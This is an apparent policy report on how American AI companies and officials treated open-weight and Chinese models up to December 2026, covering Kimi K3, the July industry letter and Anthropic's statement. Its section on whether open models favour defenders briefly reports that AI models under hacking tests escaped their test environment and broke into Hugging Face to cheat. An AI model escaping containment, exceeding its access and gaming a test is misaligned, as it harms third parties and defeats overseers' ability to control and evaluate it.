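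Companies also had commercial reasons. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that business customers wanted the flexibility of open models, and that OpenAI's shrinking lead made it harder to justify keeping all its models closed. OpenAI described the open models as a complement to its hosted ones and advised developers who needed images or built-in tools to keep using its paid service.

### Meta's turn to closed models and back

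In a 2024 essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", because it would widen access and stop a few companies from holding all the power. Fortune (2025) contrasted that essay with his July 2025 letter, in which he was more cautious about what Meta would release openly.

The change became clear on 8 April 2026, when Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, which had received a middling reaction from users. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include open models.

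Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August, again with closed weights, as Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* notes. Five days later it published the weights of Muse Glimmer and promised to open a version of Spark 1.2 within weeks. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta distilled it from a larger Muse model and released it under Apache 2.0, without the conditions that had made Llama's licence awkward. The promise to open Spark 1.2 was more significant because it was Meta's most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune (2026).

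Zuckerberg explained the policy in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published the same day. He argued that safety depends on a balance of power. His example was that courts would become less fair if only one person had a superhumanly capable lawyer, but fairer if everyone had one. He opposed restricting foreign open models because he said it would leave people with worse AI and make power more centralised. He wanted the United States to compete by removing obstacles for its own developers, including restrictions on training data and distillation.

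The comparison with lawyers is most convincing where each side can respond to the other. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a defender with the same model still has to develop and distribute a vaccine. Zuckerberg treated that risk separately, proposing tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments.

He promised to release "some" open models, which left Meta free to keep others closed. He also proposed that Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases.

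### Why Nvidia welcomes other companies' models

Nvidia benefits from open models because every downloaded model has to run on a chip, and Nvidia makes most of the advanced ones. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) gives another reason for Nvidia to support open models. OpenAI and Anthropic are large Nvidia customers, but both want to depend on it less, partly by building their own chips. If thousands of smaller companies run open models, losing some business from its largest customers would hurt Nvidia less.

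A model's origin matters little to Nvidia. An American company that runs Alibaba's Qwen on Nvidia chips is as good a customer as one that runs Llama. The exception is a model designed to run best on Huawei's chips, because it could draw users to a competitor.

Investors had feared that cheap models would need fewer chips, but use of the models grew. Taboga estimates that weekly traffic on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Traffic to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI grew nearly fortyfold in that time, although their share fell from 64% to 23%. A token from a small model needs less computing than one from a large model, so demand for chips did not grow as much as traffic. Still, open models added users without shrinking the closed models' business on OpenRouter.

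Nvidia also publishes its own models, called Nemotron, mainly for developers and businesses that want to build specialised agents. For some of them it releases training data and recipes as well as weights, which Meta did not do for Llama. This suits a chip company, because anyone who follows a recipe to train a new version needs chips. Nvidia had published models under the Nemotron name before R1, so the Nemotron 3 family of December 2025 expanded an existing strategy.

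### Where the profit goes when a model is free

Taboga explains the companies' behaviour by looking at what customers buy along with a model. Someone has to supply the computers, connect the model to company data, build an application around it and take responsibility when it fails. Publishing the weights makes the model free but leaves these other inputs as scarce as before.

Suppose a business pays $100 a month for a customer-service system, with $60 going to the model's developer and $40 to suppliers of computing and software. If an equally good model becomes free, competition may cut the total price to $60. The customer saves $40, the other suppliers share an extra $20, and the developer loses $60. The lower price also attracts new customers, who need computing and software too. Profit therefore moves towards companies that control something customers cannot easily replace, such as distribution,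 infrastructure, customer relationships or private data.

Software companies also changed their positions after free software spread in the 1990s. Microsoft was openly hostile to the free operating system Linux, but later supported it on its cloud service and charged for the computing. Taboga sees the American open-weight releases as the same strategy. The comparison is imperfect because volunteers wrote much of the early free software, while a single company pays to train each of these models and can stop publishing them.

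Share prices after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 give this account some support. Zhipu and MiniMax, Chinese companies that depend heavily on their models, fell 35% and 17%, while Alibaba and Tencent, which have large businesses besides AI, fell about 1%. But Meta, which also has a large business besides AI, fell 5.2%, slightly more than the 5.0% drop in futures linked to OpenAI. Other news, including fighting between the United States and Iran, also moved markets during those days, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

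### Testing the explanation

Taboga's argument about profits can be extended to lobbying. Companies with strong businesses other than selling models should welcome free models, while companies that depend on selling models should want limits on free competitors.

| Company | Main strength besides its models | Expected position | Position by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Support capable open models from any country | Published Nemotron and opposed restrictions |
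| Replit | A coding service that uses other companies' models | Support open models as a cheaper supply | Opposed restrictions |
| Meta | Advertising and social networks | Support open models | Turned to closed models, then resumed some open releases and opposed restrictions |
| Google | Search, cloud computing and data | Publish small models and sell the best ones | Published Gemma, kept its flagship models closed and opposed restrictions |
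| OpenAI | ChatGPT's users | Publish small models but favour limits on strong free rivals | Published gpt-oss and opposed restrictions |
| Anthropic | Business customers and coding tools | Favour limits on strong free rivals | Opposed a ban but wanted tighter controls on chips and distillation |

The explanation fits Nvidia and Replit well. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could put some pressure on prices. It also fits Google, although Google had published its first Gemma models before R1.

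Meta fits this explanation less well, because its main business hardly changed between 2024 and 2026 while its policy changed twice. The advertising income that lets Meta give models away also lets it sell them cheaply, as *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out in discussing the closed Muse Spark 1.1. Meta had also begun offering a coding agent, which free copies of its best model might undercut. That could explain why Meta turned to closed models, but not why it promised to open Spark 1.2. Commercial motives can be found for each decision afterwards, but they don't help much in predicting Meta's next one.

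OpenAI is the hardest case, but the strength of its other products helps explain why it released gpt-oss. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025 in which closed models handled about 80% of tokens, even though open models reached about 90% of their performance. The closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, and the open ones $0.23. Customers were evidently paying for more than performance, so OpenAI could give away small models without losing most of its sales. Some customers will still switch for a lower price, though. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

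None of this explains why OpenAI would defend access to Chinese models that are close in capability to its own best models. In March 2025 it proposed limits on some Chinese models, but by July 2026 it was arguing against restrictions.

### The action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

One explanation is that OpenAI had come to fear government control over which models companies could sell. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced two of Anthropic's closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market for nearly three weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, the White House had identified a security vulnerability, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The government responded with export controls that applied to foreign users, but Anthropic probably could not separate those users from American ones quickly enough to keep the models running for anyone.

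OpenAI also came under official scrutiny that month. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the company had to work "very closely with the government" before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in late June. The administration was also preparing a nominally voluntary process for companies to submit advanced models before release. If officials could ban Chinese open models on security grounds, they could use the same reasoning against an American closed model. On 23 July Brockman told reporters that "having more models is a good thing" but avoided directly opposing a ban. Forlini suggested that fear of intervention might be a motive, which Brockman did not confirm.

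The government's action against Anthropic could explain OpenAI's opposition to restrictions in July 2026, since the timing fits. It cannot explain Altman's remark or gpt-oss, which both came at least ten months before the government acted.

Anthropic's behaviour is a bigger problem for this explanation. As the company that had lost sales to government action, it had the most reason to sign the industry's July letter against restrictions, but it was the only leading American developer that declined. Amodei called a ban protectionist and ineffective, but he also asked for stronger safety testing of all models, open and closed. Anthropic had also proposed a regulator to screen advanced models before release. Fear of government control may have influenced OpenAI, but it does not lead every closed-model company to the same position.

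### When interest and belief agree

For several of these positions, outsiders cannot tell whether the company acted out of self-interest or belief. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says open models improve security and speed up innovation, but such models also help Nvidia sell chips, so he would say this whether or not he believed it. If a popular open model ran best on Huawei's chips and Nvidia still defended access to it, that would be better evidence that the company believes in its stated principles.

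The companies' positions on distillation also match their commercial interests, so they don't show whether principle or self-interest is the motive. Zuckerberg defends distillation as the freedom to learn from anything one can observe, and Meta, which has struggled to keep up with its rivals, would gain from learning from their models. Anthropic, which would lose if others learned from its models, accuses Chinese companies of using distillation to copy Claude on an industrial scale. Zuckerberg's support for chip export controls doesn't reveal his motive either, since the controls slow Meta's foreign competitors as well as serving the American leadership he says he wants.

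Cases in which a company's interest conflicts with its stated belief are more informative. In August 2026 Zuckerberg wrote that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Five days earlier, Meta had launched its own best model with closed weights. This only partly contradicts his statement, because the public could use the model through Meta's service and Meta was promising to release weights. But Meta's 2024 case for openness was about letting people control their own copies, and the company set that aside when it had a new closed product to launch.

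Amodei opposed banning Chinese models, even though a ban would have removed cheap competitors from Anthropic's home market. This is some evidence that he acted on belief rather than commercial interest. It is not conclusive, because he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Both measures would weaken the same competitors without taking models away from American customers.

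## Whether the new positions held when Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model closer to the best American ones than any since R1. Most American companies, China hawks and safety advocates had already formed views on strong Chinese open models, but they had rarely had to defend them against a government preparing to act. Within about a week, senior officials were threatening Chinese AI companies with sanctions.

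### A bigger model at a higher price

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. It uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, or roughly 50 billion parameters. Taboga reports that K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's set of reasoning, coding and knowledge tests. Only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
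| Announced | 20 January 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Price per million tokens (input / output) | $0.55 / $2.19 | $3 / $15 |
| Price of a leading OpenAI model | $15 / $60 (o1-preview) | $5 / $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| S&P 500 during the market reaction | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |

R1 had cost about a twenty-seventh as much as OpenAI's model. K3's output price was half of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the saving was smaller in practice because K3 generates so many tokens before it answers. It produced about 130 million output tokens on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index tests, compared with 63 million for the median model. At $15 per million, K3's tokens account for about $1,950 of the $2,437 it cost to run it through the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $3,443, so K3 was 29% cheaper. The Decoder's *Just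 like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes another Artificial Analysis measure, on which K3 cost $0.94 per task and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04. K3 was also less than half as fast.

Investors in chip companies therefore had less to fear than in January 2025, when R1 made them question how many chips anyone would need. Taboga interprets K3 as one more supplier entering at an existing price, which would explain why the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax lost the most. Other news also moved share prices in those days.

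Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, with a less generous licence than R1's. According to Notebookcheck, a business with turnover above $20 million in any twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can sell access to the model. With R1, competition among hosts had tied the price of access to the cost of renting chips. Moonshot's condition affects few companies, but they include the large cloud providers, so Moonshot can charge its biggest potential competitors for a model that almost everyone else gets free.

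Within days of the announcement, demand for Kimi K3 exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, and the company stopped taking new subscribers. The AI Daily Brief's *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who saw this as proof that chip controls were limiting China's ability to run models, even if they had not prevented all training.

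### How much of a surprise was it?

In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert thought the gap between the best open and closed models, or between Chinese and American ones, had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine. The blogger Zvi, who worries more than Lambert about catastrophic risks, wrote in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind, and guessed six. He noted that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's capabilities index fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. K3 was less impressive at hacking. Semafor reported that it was far behind the leading American models at finding vulnerabilities, and CAISI's tests put it between Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

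American developers, too, had adopted Chinese open-weight models before K3 appeared. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that these models already held the top five places on OpenRouter when K3 was released. K3 was less of a technical surprise than R1, and its effect was mostly political.

David Sacks, who was still advising the White House from outside, used K3 to argue against approval rules for AI. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) interpreted this as a reply to Anthropic, which five weeks earlier had proposed letting the government block frontier models that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a developer's global revenue. Sacks argued that Chinese developers would never submit to such a process, and he took the limits of American rules as a reason to have fewer of them.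 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the same limits but treated them as a problem for safety policy. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) wrote that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies whose services someone can supervise, and that a downloadable model as strong as K3 breaks this assumption. He also expected K3 to do a lot of good.

### What officials considered

Most of the measures that officials discussed in July 2026 were not new. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises an Axios report based on unnamed sources, who described several earlier proposals:

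- In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber director's office considered warning businesses about Chinese AI developers.
- The White House considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
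- Commerce officials circulated draft rules that would have used powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who worried about innovation had stopped these proposals. By July 2026 several of those officials had left, and others more concerned with national security had gained influence. They now favoured discouraging Chinese models gradually, through government purchasing rules, threats of Entity List action and public security warnings. One source called this "slower and more durable" than a ban.

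The Entity List restricts what Americans may export to a company, so a designation would make American technology harder for Moonshot to buy but would not stop Americans from downloading K3. ChinaTechNews reports that a designation would effectively cut off American access without a licence, but Zhipu's case suggests otherwise, since American companies were using its GLM-5.2 when it was already on the list. The liability order could have had a much larger effect. No host can prove that a model contains no hidden trigger, so a cautious cloud provider would probably have dropped Chinese models altogether.

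The threats became public the week after the announcement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Moonshot denied Kratsios's accusation, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*.

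Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) pointed out that the alleged wrongdoing involved fraudulent access to American services and smuggled chips, rather than open weights. A company could do the same things and keep its model closed. Punishing Moonshot for theft and discouraging Americans from using K3 are separate policies, and evidence of theft is little help in judging whether K3 is safe to run.

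### Ball's prediction

Dean Ball started the month's loudest argument on 17 July with a post on X, which onusoz (2026) reproduced in full. Ball had drafted the White House's AI Action Plan, which supported open models, and was now head of strategic futures at OpenAI. He called K3 a very good model and didn't think distillation could explain its performance. He also argued that open models slow AI down by discouraging further investment.

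Lambert agreed, explaining that free competitors cut the profits closed laboratories would otherwise reinvest. He welcomed this effect because a slower pace would give society more time to deal with new capabilities. Safety advocates who want a slowdown usually seek it through agreements or laws, while Lambert, an advocate of open models, expected some of it to come from price competition.

Another passage in Ball's post caused more anger. He guessed that the Trump administration would eventually realise that its best strategy was to make Chinese open models legally risky to use, without banning them. Agencies could issue informal warnings, such as a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible backdoors, and regulated companies would avoid the models. The warnings need not be "that well justified". He thought officials would probably not want to scare the biggest cloud companies out of hosting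 Chinese models, because start-ups would then turn to less reputable hosts.

CEPA, a Washington think tank, later described Ball as an advocate of such warnings. The Decoder reported them as a prediction, which fits his words better. He wrote "I would guess" and "I'd assume", and did not say that the government should give such warnings. He also said he might be comfortable with open models at K3's level of risk. But he called the warnings the administration's best strategy and explained how to carry it out well, so people understandably took this as advice, especially since he worked for one of Moonshot's competitors.

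Sacks called the "weaponization of regulatory uncertainty" unacceptable, and the entrepreneur Will Manidis objected that the approach amounted to hidden protectionism. That is a serious objection to warnings without evidence, because a vague bulletin can shift as many customers to American developers as a formal ban. A ban needs a legal basis and companies can challenge it in court, but a bulletin gives them little to challenge.

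The objection is weaker when the warning describes a real flaw. Just Security cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a request mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. A bank would want to know that about a model, regardless of who benefits from the warning. Officials could answer the charge of protectionism by publishing such tests and running them on American models too.

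### The letter of 24 July

Jensen Huang published the industry's reply, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, in his first post on X. Willison says Microsoft organised it. NVIDIA's original version had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. Willison counted 235 signatories on 2 August, and a later August version lists around 270, including Amazon and SpaceX.

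The signatories compared open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They argued that open models let organisations keep control of their data, avoid depending on one provider, and use cheap models for simple tasks instead of paying frontier prices for everything. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

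*Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) notes that the signatories did not mention China or Moonshot. Their statement's title and opening appeal to American leadership, but its arguments about cost and control apply equally to K3. DoorDash, which House committees were investigating for its use of Chinese models, signed a later version. So did companies that compete directly with Chinese developers, and the French company Mistral had been among the first 25 signatories. By leaving China out, the organisers could unite companies that wanted to supply an American alternative with companies that wanted to keep using the models they already had.

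The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them after release and nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that openness lets more people find flaws. They added that closed models can also fail, and that relying on a few of them would create single points of failure. They wanted protections based on "real and demonstrated harms", not on an assumption that closed systems are safer.

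Their passage on distillation was more surprising, since it came two days after Kratsios's accusation. They called distillation a common and legitimate technique that policymakers should not confuse with misappropriation. They also accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" were a real concern, and said the government should address them with targeted legal and commercial measures.

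This wording let companies with opposed interests sign the same text. Meta could read it as a defence of learning from competitors' models, while OpenAI, which in 2025 had suspected DeepSeek of copying its models, could read it as support for acting against copiers. They still disagreed about whether it is unlawful for a developer to break a provider's terms of use, and the letter did not commit them to an answer.

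### Anthropic's statement of 27 July

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that did not sign. Three days later, Dario Amodei wrote in an Anthropic statement that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

His main fear was that authoritarian governments would build AI more powerful than America's and use it for military dominance or repression. He argued that this danger was the same whether or not they published the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. He also feared that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open weights could be riskier than closed ones for such attacks, but that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be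 legitimate American businesses. The industry's signatories had not made this argument against a ban, which holds even if open models are dangerous.

Amodei asked the government for three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He conceded that the tests would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement. He thought China might cooperate in a limited way against AI-made biological weapons because it would benefit too.

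| Question | July letter | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Should the government ban open weights? | No | No |
| Do open weights help customers and competition? | Yes | Yes, at least for some uses |
| Can a developer recall published weights? | No | No |
| How should the government treat distillation? | Targeted measures against unlawful copying, and protection for ordinary use | Targeted measures, and a crackdown on industrial-scale operations |
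| Does wide access favour defenders? | Yes | Not necessarily, and perhaps the reverse in biology |
| Should safety tests be compulsory before release? | No such request; protections should follow demonstrated harms | Yes, above a level of capability |
| Should the government tighten chip controls on China? | Not discussed | Yes |

The two texts overlap a good deal on distillation. The signatories had accepted that some copying was a problem, and Amodei noted that he agreed with them about targeted measures. He differed mainly in thinking the problem was more serious, because he believed copying let China partly evade the chip controls.

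The two texts disagree most sharply over timing. Waiting for demonstrated harm is tolerable for a closed model because the developer can change or withdraw it. Nobody can withdraw published weights, as both texts accept, so by the time an open model has done demonstrable harm, anyone who wants to repeat it already has the means. Testing before release avoids this if the developer submits the model. According to Zvi, Moonshot did not submit K3 for the White House's voluntary 30-day review.

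Under Anthropic's June proposal, tests would be compulsory and the government could block a model that failed, so some open models would be illegal to publish. Amodei opposed a ban on open weights "as a category", which leaves room for blocking particular models. A signatory who feared premature restrictions could reasonably count the proposal as one. Unless China took part, the rule would mainly affect American developers of open models, the group that many hawks and open-source advocates wanted to help.

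Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposed making foreign developers' access to the American market depend on passing safety tests. That would protect customers and give Moonshot a commercial reason to cooperate. By Amodei's own reasoning, however, it would do little to stop criminals, who could still download a model that had failed the tests.

### Do open models favour defenders?

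The signatories had a good example from that same month. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its models with their safeguards turned off. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. When Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with leading closed models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because it required submitting real attack commands. The staff instead ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on their own hardware and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

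An American company used a Chinese open model to recover from an attack by American closed models. Uren took the case as one reason not to ban foreign open models. It shows that open models can help defenders and that safeguards on closed models can hinder their work. But it does not show that defenders gain more than attackers, who can also run GLM-5.2. Closed-model companies could fix part of the problem by placing fewer restrictions on verified security teams, as Anthropic had done for the organisations it allowed to use Mythos Preview.

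Amodei gave the example of biology, where he worried that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. In software, a defender who finds a flaw first can often fix it within days. The claim that wide access favours defenders is therefore more plausible for hacking than for biology, and the signatories supported it mainly with arguments about cybersecurity.

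Lambert wrote in July that the harm would be relatively minor if Anthropic released Mythos openly, but even in hacking he wanted closed models to stay several months ahead of similar open ones, as a natural buffer. Lambert, an advocate of open models, was therefore relying on the same delay that safety advocates wanted, though he thought law could do little to lengthen it.

### From August to December

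In August the administration left open models out of its voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI, according to American media reports cited by KrASIA. Amodei had wanted compulsory testing for every sufficiently capable model, including open ones.

Analysts also expected no action before a planned September meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. Aalok Mehta of CSIS thought neither government wanted to spoil the meeting, and that the administration might be holding measures in reserve. Xi had endorsed open-source AI at a conference in July, but some reports suggested that his government was considering limits on exporting new open models. Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers had been predicting a Chinese retreat from openness ever since R1, but the releases had continued.

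The security agencies' advisory of 8 September on Chinese distillation supported the charge against Moonshot, which strengthened the argument for sanctions on developers. It did less to strengthen the argument for a ban on use, because a company that runs K3 on its own servers has not copied anyone's model, and whether K3 is safe for that company is still an open question.

Reuters reported in September that a U.S. government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

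In July, Uren thought it seemed certain that some Chinese companies would go on the Entity List. Two months after the advisory, American officials had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters report carried in ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). On 18 November Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had considered making companies such as Airbnb disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. Three people familiar with the plan described it as a way to discourage reliance on the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

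John Moolenaar welcomed the idea two days before he and Andrew Garbarino published their House report. Airbnb replied that it used only a few Chinese models, all through approved American providers, and that most of its AI came from American developers.

A disclosure rule would help people who, like Cursor's customers, did not know they were using a Chinese model. It would be harder to justify if it covered only Chinese models and left out any test results. Guests who read on Airbnb's website that it uses Qwen would learn where the model came from, but not whether it had flaws or where their data went. Reuters called the approach "name and shame". Its effect would depend on how much customers already distrusted China.

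Ball's forecast looked roughly right by then. As he had guessed, the administration was trying to discourage Chinese models without banning them. But it was considering public embarrassment rather than bulletins from bank regulators, and had not adopted that approach. This doesn't show that officials followed his advice, since some had considered similar warnings in 2025.

The side defending access to open-weight models kept organising. In August the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for enterprise software companies, published *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026). The group asked the government to keep its purchasing neutral between open and closed models, and to hold organisations responsible for how they use a model rather than how its developer released it. It also wanted official guidance on checking an open model's origin and whether anyone had tampered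 with it. On 2 December it again urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

The Alliance's request for guidance resembles the House chairmen's proposal for a standard on recording models' origins. But its request for neutral purchasing conflicts with the chairmen's wish to bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, unless neutrality applies only to whether a model is open or closed, not to where it was developed.

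In early December 2026 there was still no general federal ban on Chinese open-weight models, so a private company could download K3 and build a product on it. Federal restrictions applied to narrower groups, such as the Pentagon, which had to exclude DeepSeek's AI. Taboga notes that Congress had not passed the No Adversarial AI Act by August. With some exceptions, that bill would have kept federal agencies from buying or using AI from China and other foreign adversaries, but it would not have applied to private companies. The November rule on renting chips put more direct pressure on Chinese developers by limiting the computing power they could use, but it did not restrict who could use their models.

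### Which positions survived

Of the new positions, opposition to a ban held up best and gained supporters. OpenAI had proposed limits on some Chinese models in March 2025 but signed a letter against restrictions in July 2026. Anthropic opposed a ban but did not sign. Philippe Lemoine, a commentator quoted by The AI Daily Brief, had described a coalition inside the administration in which industry lobbyists, China hawks and people worried about advanced AI all wanted to restrict Chinese open models for different reasons. If such a coalition existed, it could not count on Anthropic, the safety-minded company most likely to support it, to back a ban.

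The industry's resistance and Trump's diplomacy with Xi may each have kept the government from acting. Reuters's sources mentioned both, and people outside the administration can't easily tell which mattered more.

Hawks still wanted to reduce American reliance on Chinese models, but Josh Hawley's proposal to ban Chinese AI technology outright had little influence on what officials were considering. The idea that America should build its own open models also survived, and hawks and open-source advocates agreed on it in late 2026. However, the July letter shows that many companies were at least as interested in keeping access to foreign models.

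K3 provided mixed evidence for chip controls. A Chinese company had again built a model within months of the frontier, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that controls would keep China well behind. But Moonshot was short of computing power, as supporters of the controls would predict. Amodei did not change his position, and the administration tightened the controls in November.

Confidence that open models would do little harm weakened as the models got better at hacking. The letter and Lambert's article both appeared in July. K3 was then the strongest open model announced, and it was not especially good at hacking. About a month after K3's weights came out, Zhipu published GLM-5.3, which performed about as well as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. In that case, Lambert's natural buffer lasted less than five months. The attacks on South Korean financial institutions followed, reportedly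 carried out with a tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

Safety advocates could cite all this as support for testing models before release, but they had won less in policy, since the administration had exempted open models from review just before GLM-5.3 appeared. Their opponents had asked for protections tied to demonstrated harms. A break-in at several large banks is a demonstrated harm by any ordinary standard, although investigators would still have to establish how much the open model contributed. The signatories had not specified how much harm would justify a restriction or what kind they would accept.

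## How much of the change DeepSeek caused

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump took office and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. The order had required the Commerce Department to study the risks of open models, as the Internet Governance Project noted, and had led to the government's 2024 consultation on open weights. Anyone who compares American AI policy before and after R1 is therefore also comparing two administrations.

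R1 did not cause Trump to revoke the order, which he had promised to do during his campaign. It is also very unlikely to have caused his decision to have an AI Action Plan written, because he told officials to write it on 23 January and investors did not react to R1 until 27 January. R1 could still have influenced what officials put in the plan by July.

### Rival explanations

Besides R1, at least four things could explain why people changed their positions or arguments. We would expect each to have affected different people at different times.

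| Explanation | Who should have moved | When |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 | People of any party whose position depended on a belief that R1 contradicted | Within weeks or months of January 2025 |
| The new administration | Officials, Republicans and groups seeking influence with them | From the November 2024 election |
| Company interests | Companies, depending on their products and competitors | At a different time for each company |
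| Arguments already in circulation | Almost nobody, though existing supporters would reach a larger audience | No particular date |
| The gradual rise of Qwen and other Chinese models | Developers first, then analysts and politicians | Steadily from late 2024, with no jump in January |

The new administration best explains why AI companies began to avoid the word "safety", since DeepSeek gave them no reason to. Vice President JD Vance gave them one in February 2025, when he said in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. A month later, according to Platformer, Meta's submission on the Action Plan did not contain the word, and Anthropic used it only when discussing the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body.

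The change of president explains less of the shift on open weights themselves. Biden's officials had already decided against restricting them, and Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group, had praised NTIA's 2024 report for recommending that the government preserve openness. Republicans also disagreed after R1, when Josh Hawley proposed a ban on Chinese AI and John Cornyn welcomed the open release.

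Company interests can account for several corporate positions, but not for those of think tanks that sell no models.

Other Chinese models were already improving when R1 appeared. At the House hearing on DeepSeek in April 2025, Adam Thierer also named models from Alibaba and Tencent as competitive threats, according to TechTarget's *Policymakers weigh U.S.-China AI competition after DeepSeek*. Among the witnesses, Thierer wanted more open-source AI, Gregory Allen wanted better-staffed export control agencies, and Julia Stoyanovich of New York University wanted more federal research. R1 made all three requests seem more urgent, but Congress still had to choose among them.

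### What researchers found in the two consultations

The government asked for comments on open weights in February and March 2024, and on the AI Action Plan in the same months of 2025. The responses from organisations that answered both allow a rough before-and-after comparison.

Support for openness was already common among people who submitted comments in 2024. Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, counted 326 distinct comments, about three-quarters of them from individuals, and found that most supported open-source AI. The commenters were more supportive than the general public. In a 2023 YouGov poll that Aaronson cites, 23% of respondents supported open-sourcing powerful models and 47% opposed it.

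The 2025 consultation, held less than two months after R1's release, drew 10,068 submissions. The Institute for Progress used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations, mainly from the 721 submissions by organisations. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that only 156 of the recommendations (about 3%) concerned open-source AI, compared with 194 on export controls and 1,129 on infrastructure. Most of the export-control recommendations were for stronger or more effective controls, so R1 had evidently not persuaded these organisations that the controls were useless.

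Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) analysed the 2025 submissions in *The People Have Spoken* and found that "national security hawks" disagreed about openness. Meta wanted the government to promote exports of open models, while Anthropic and Amazon saw openness as a security risk. But the researchers used a language model to sort the comments, and told it to label as a hawk anyone who stressed American leadership in international competition. That definition covers many companies that only wanted to sell more abroad. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that companies had adopted hawkish language than that hawks had changed their minds.

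Public comments are also attempts to persuade, so they are an imperfect record of what organisations believe. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. None of these four studies tracks how the same organisations' positions on open weights changed between the two consultations.

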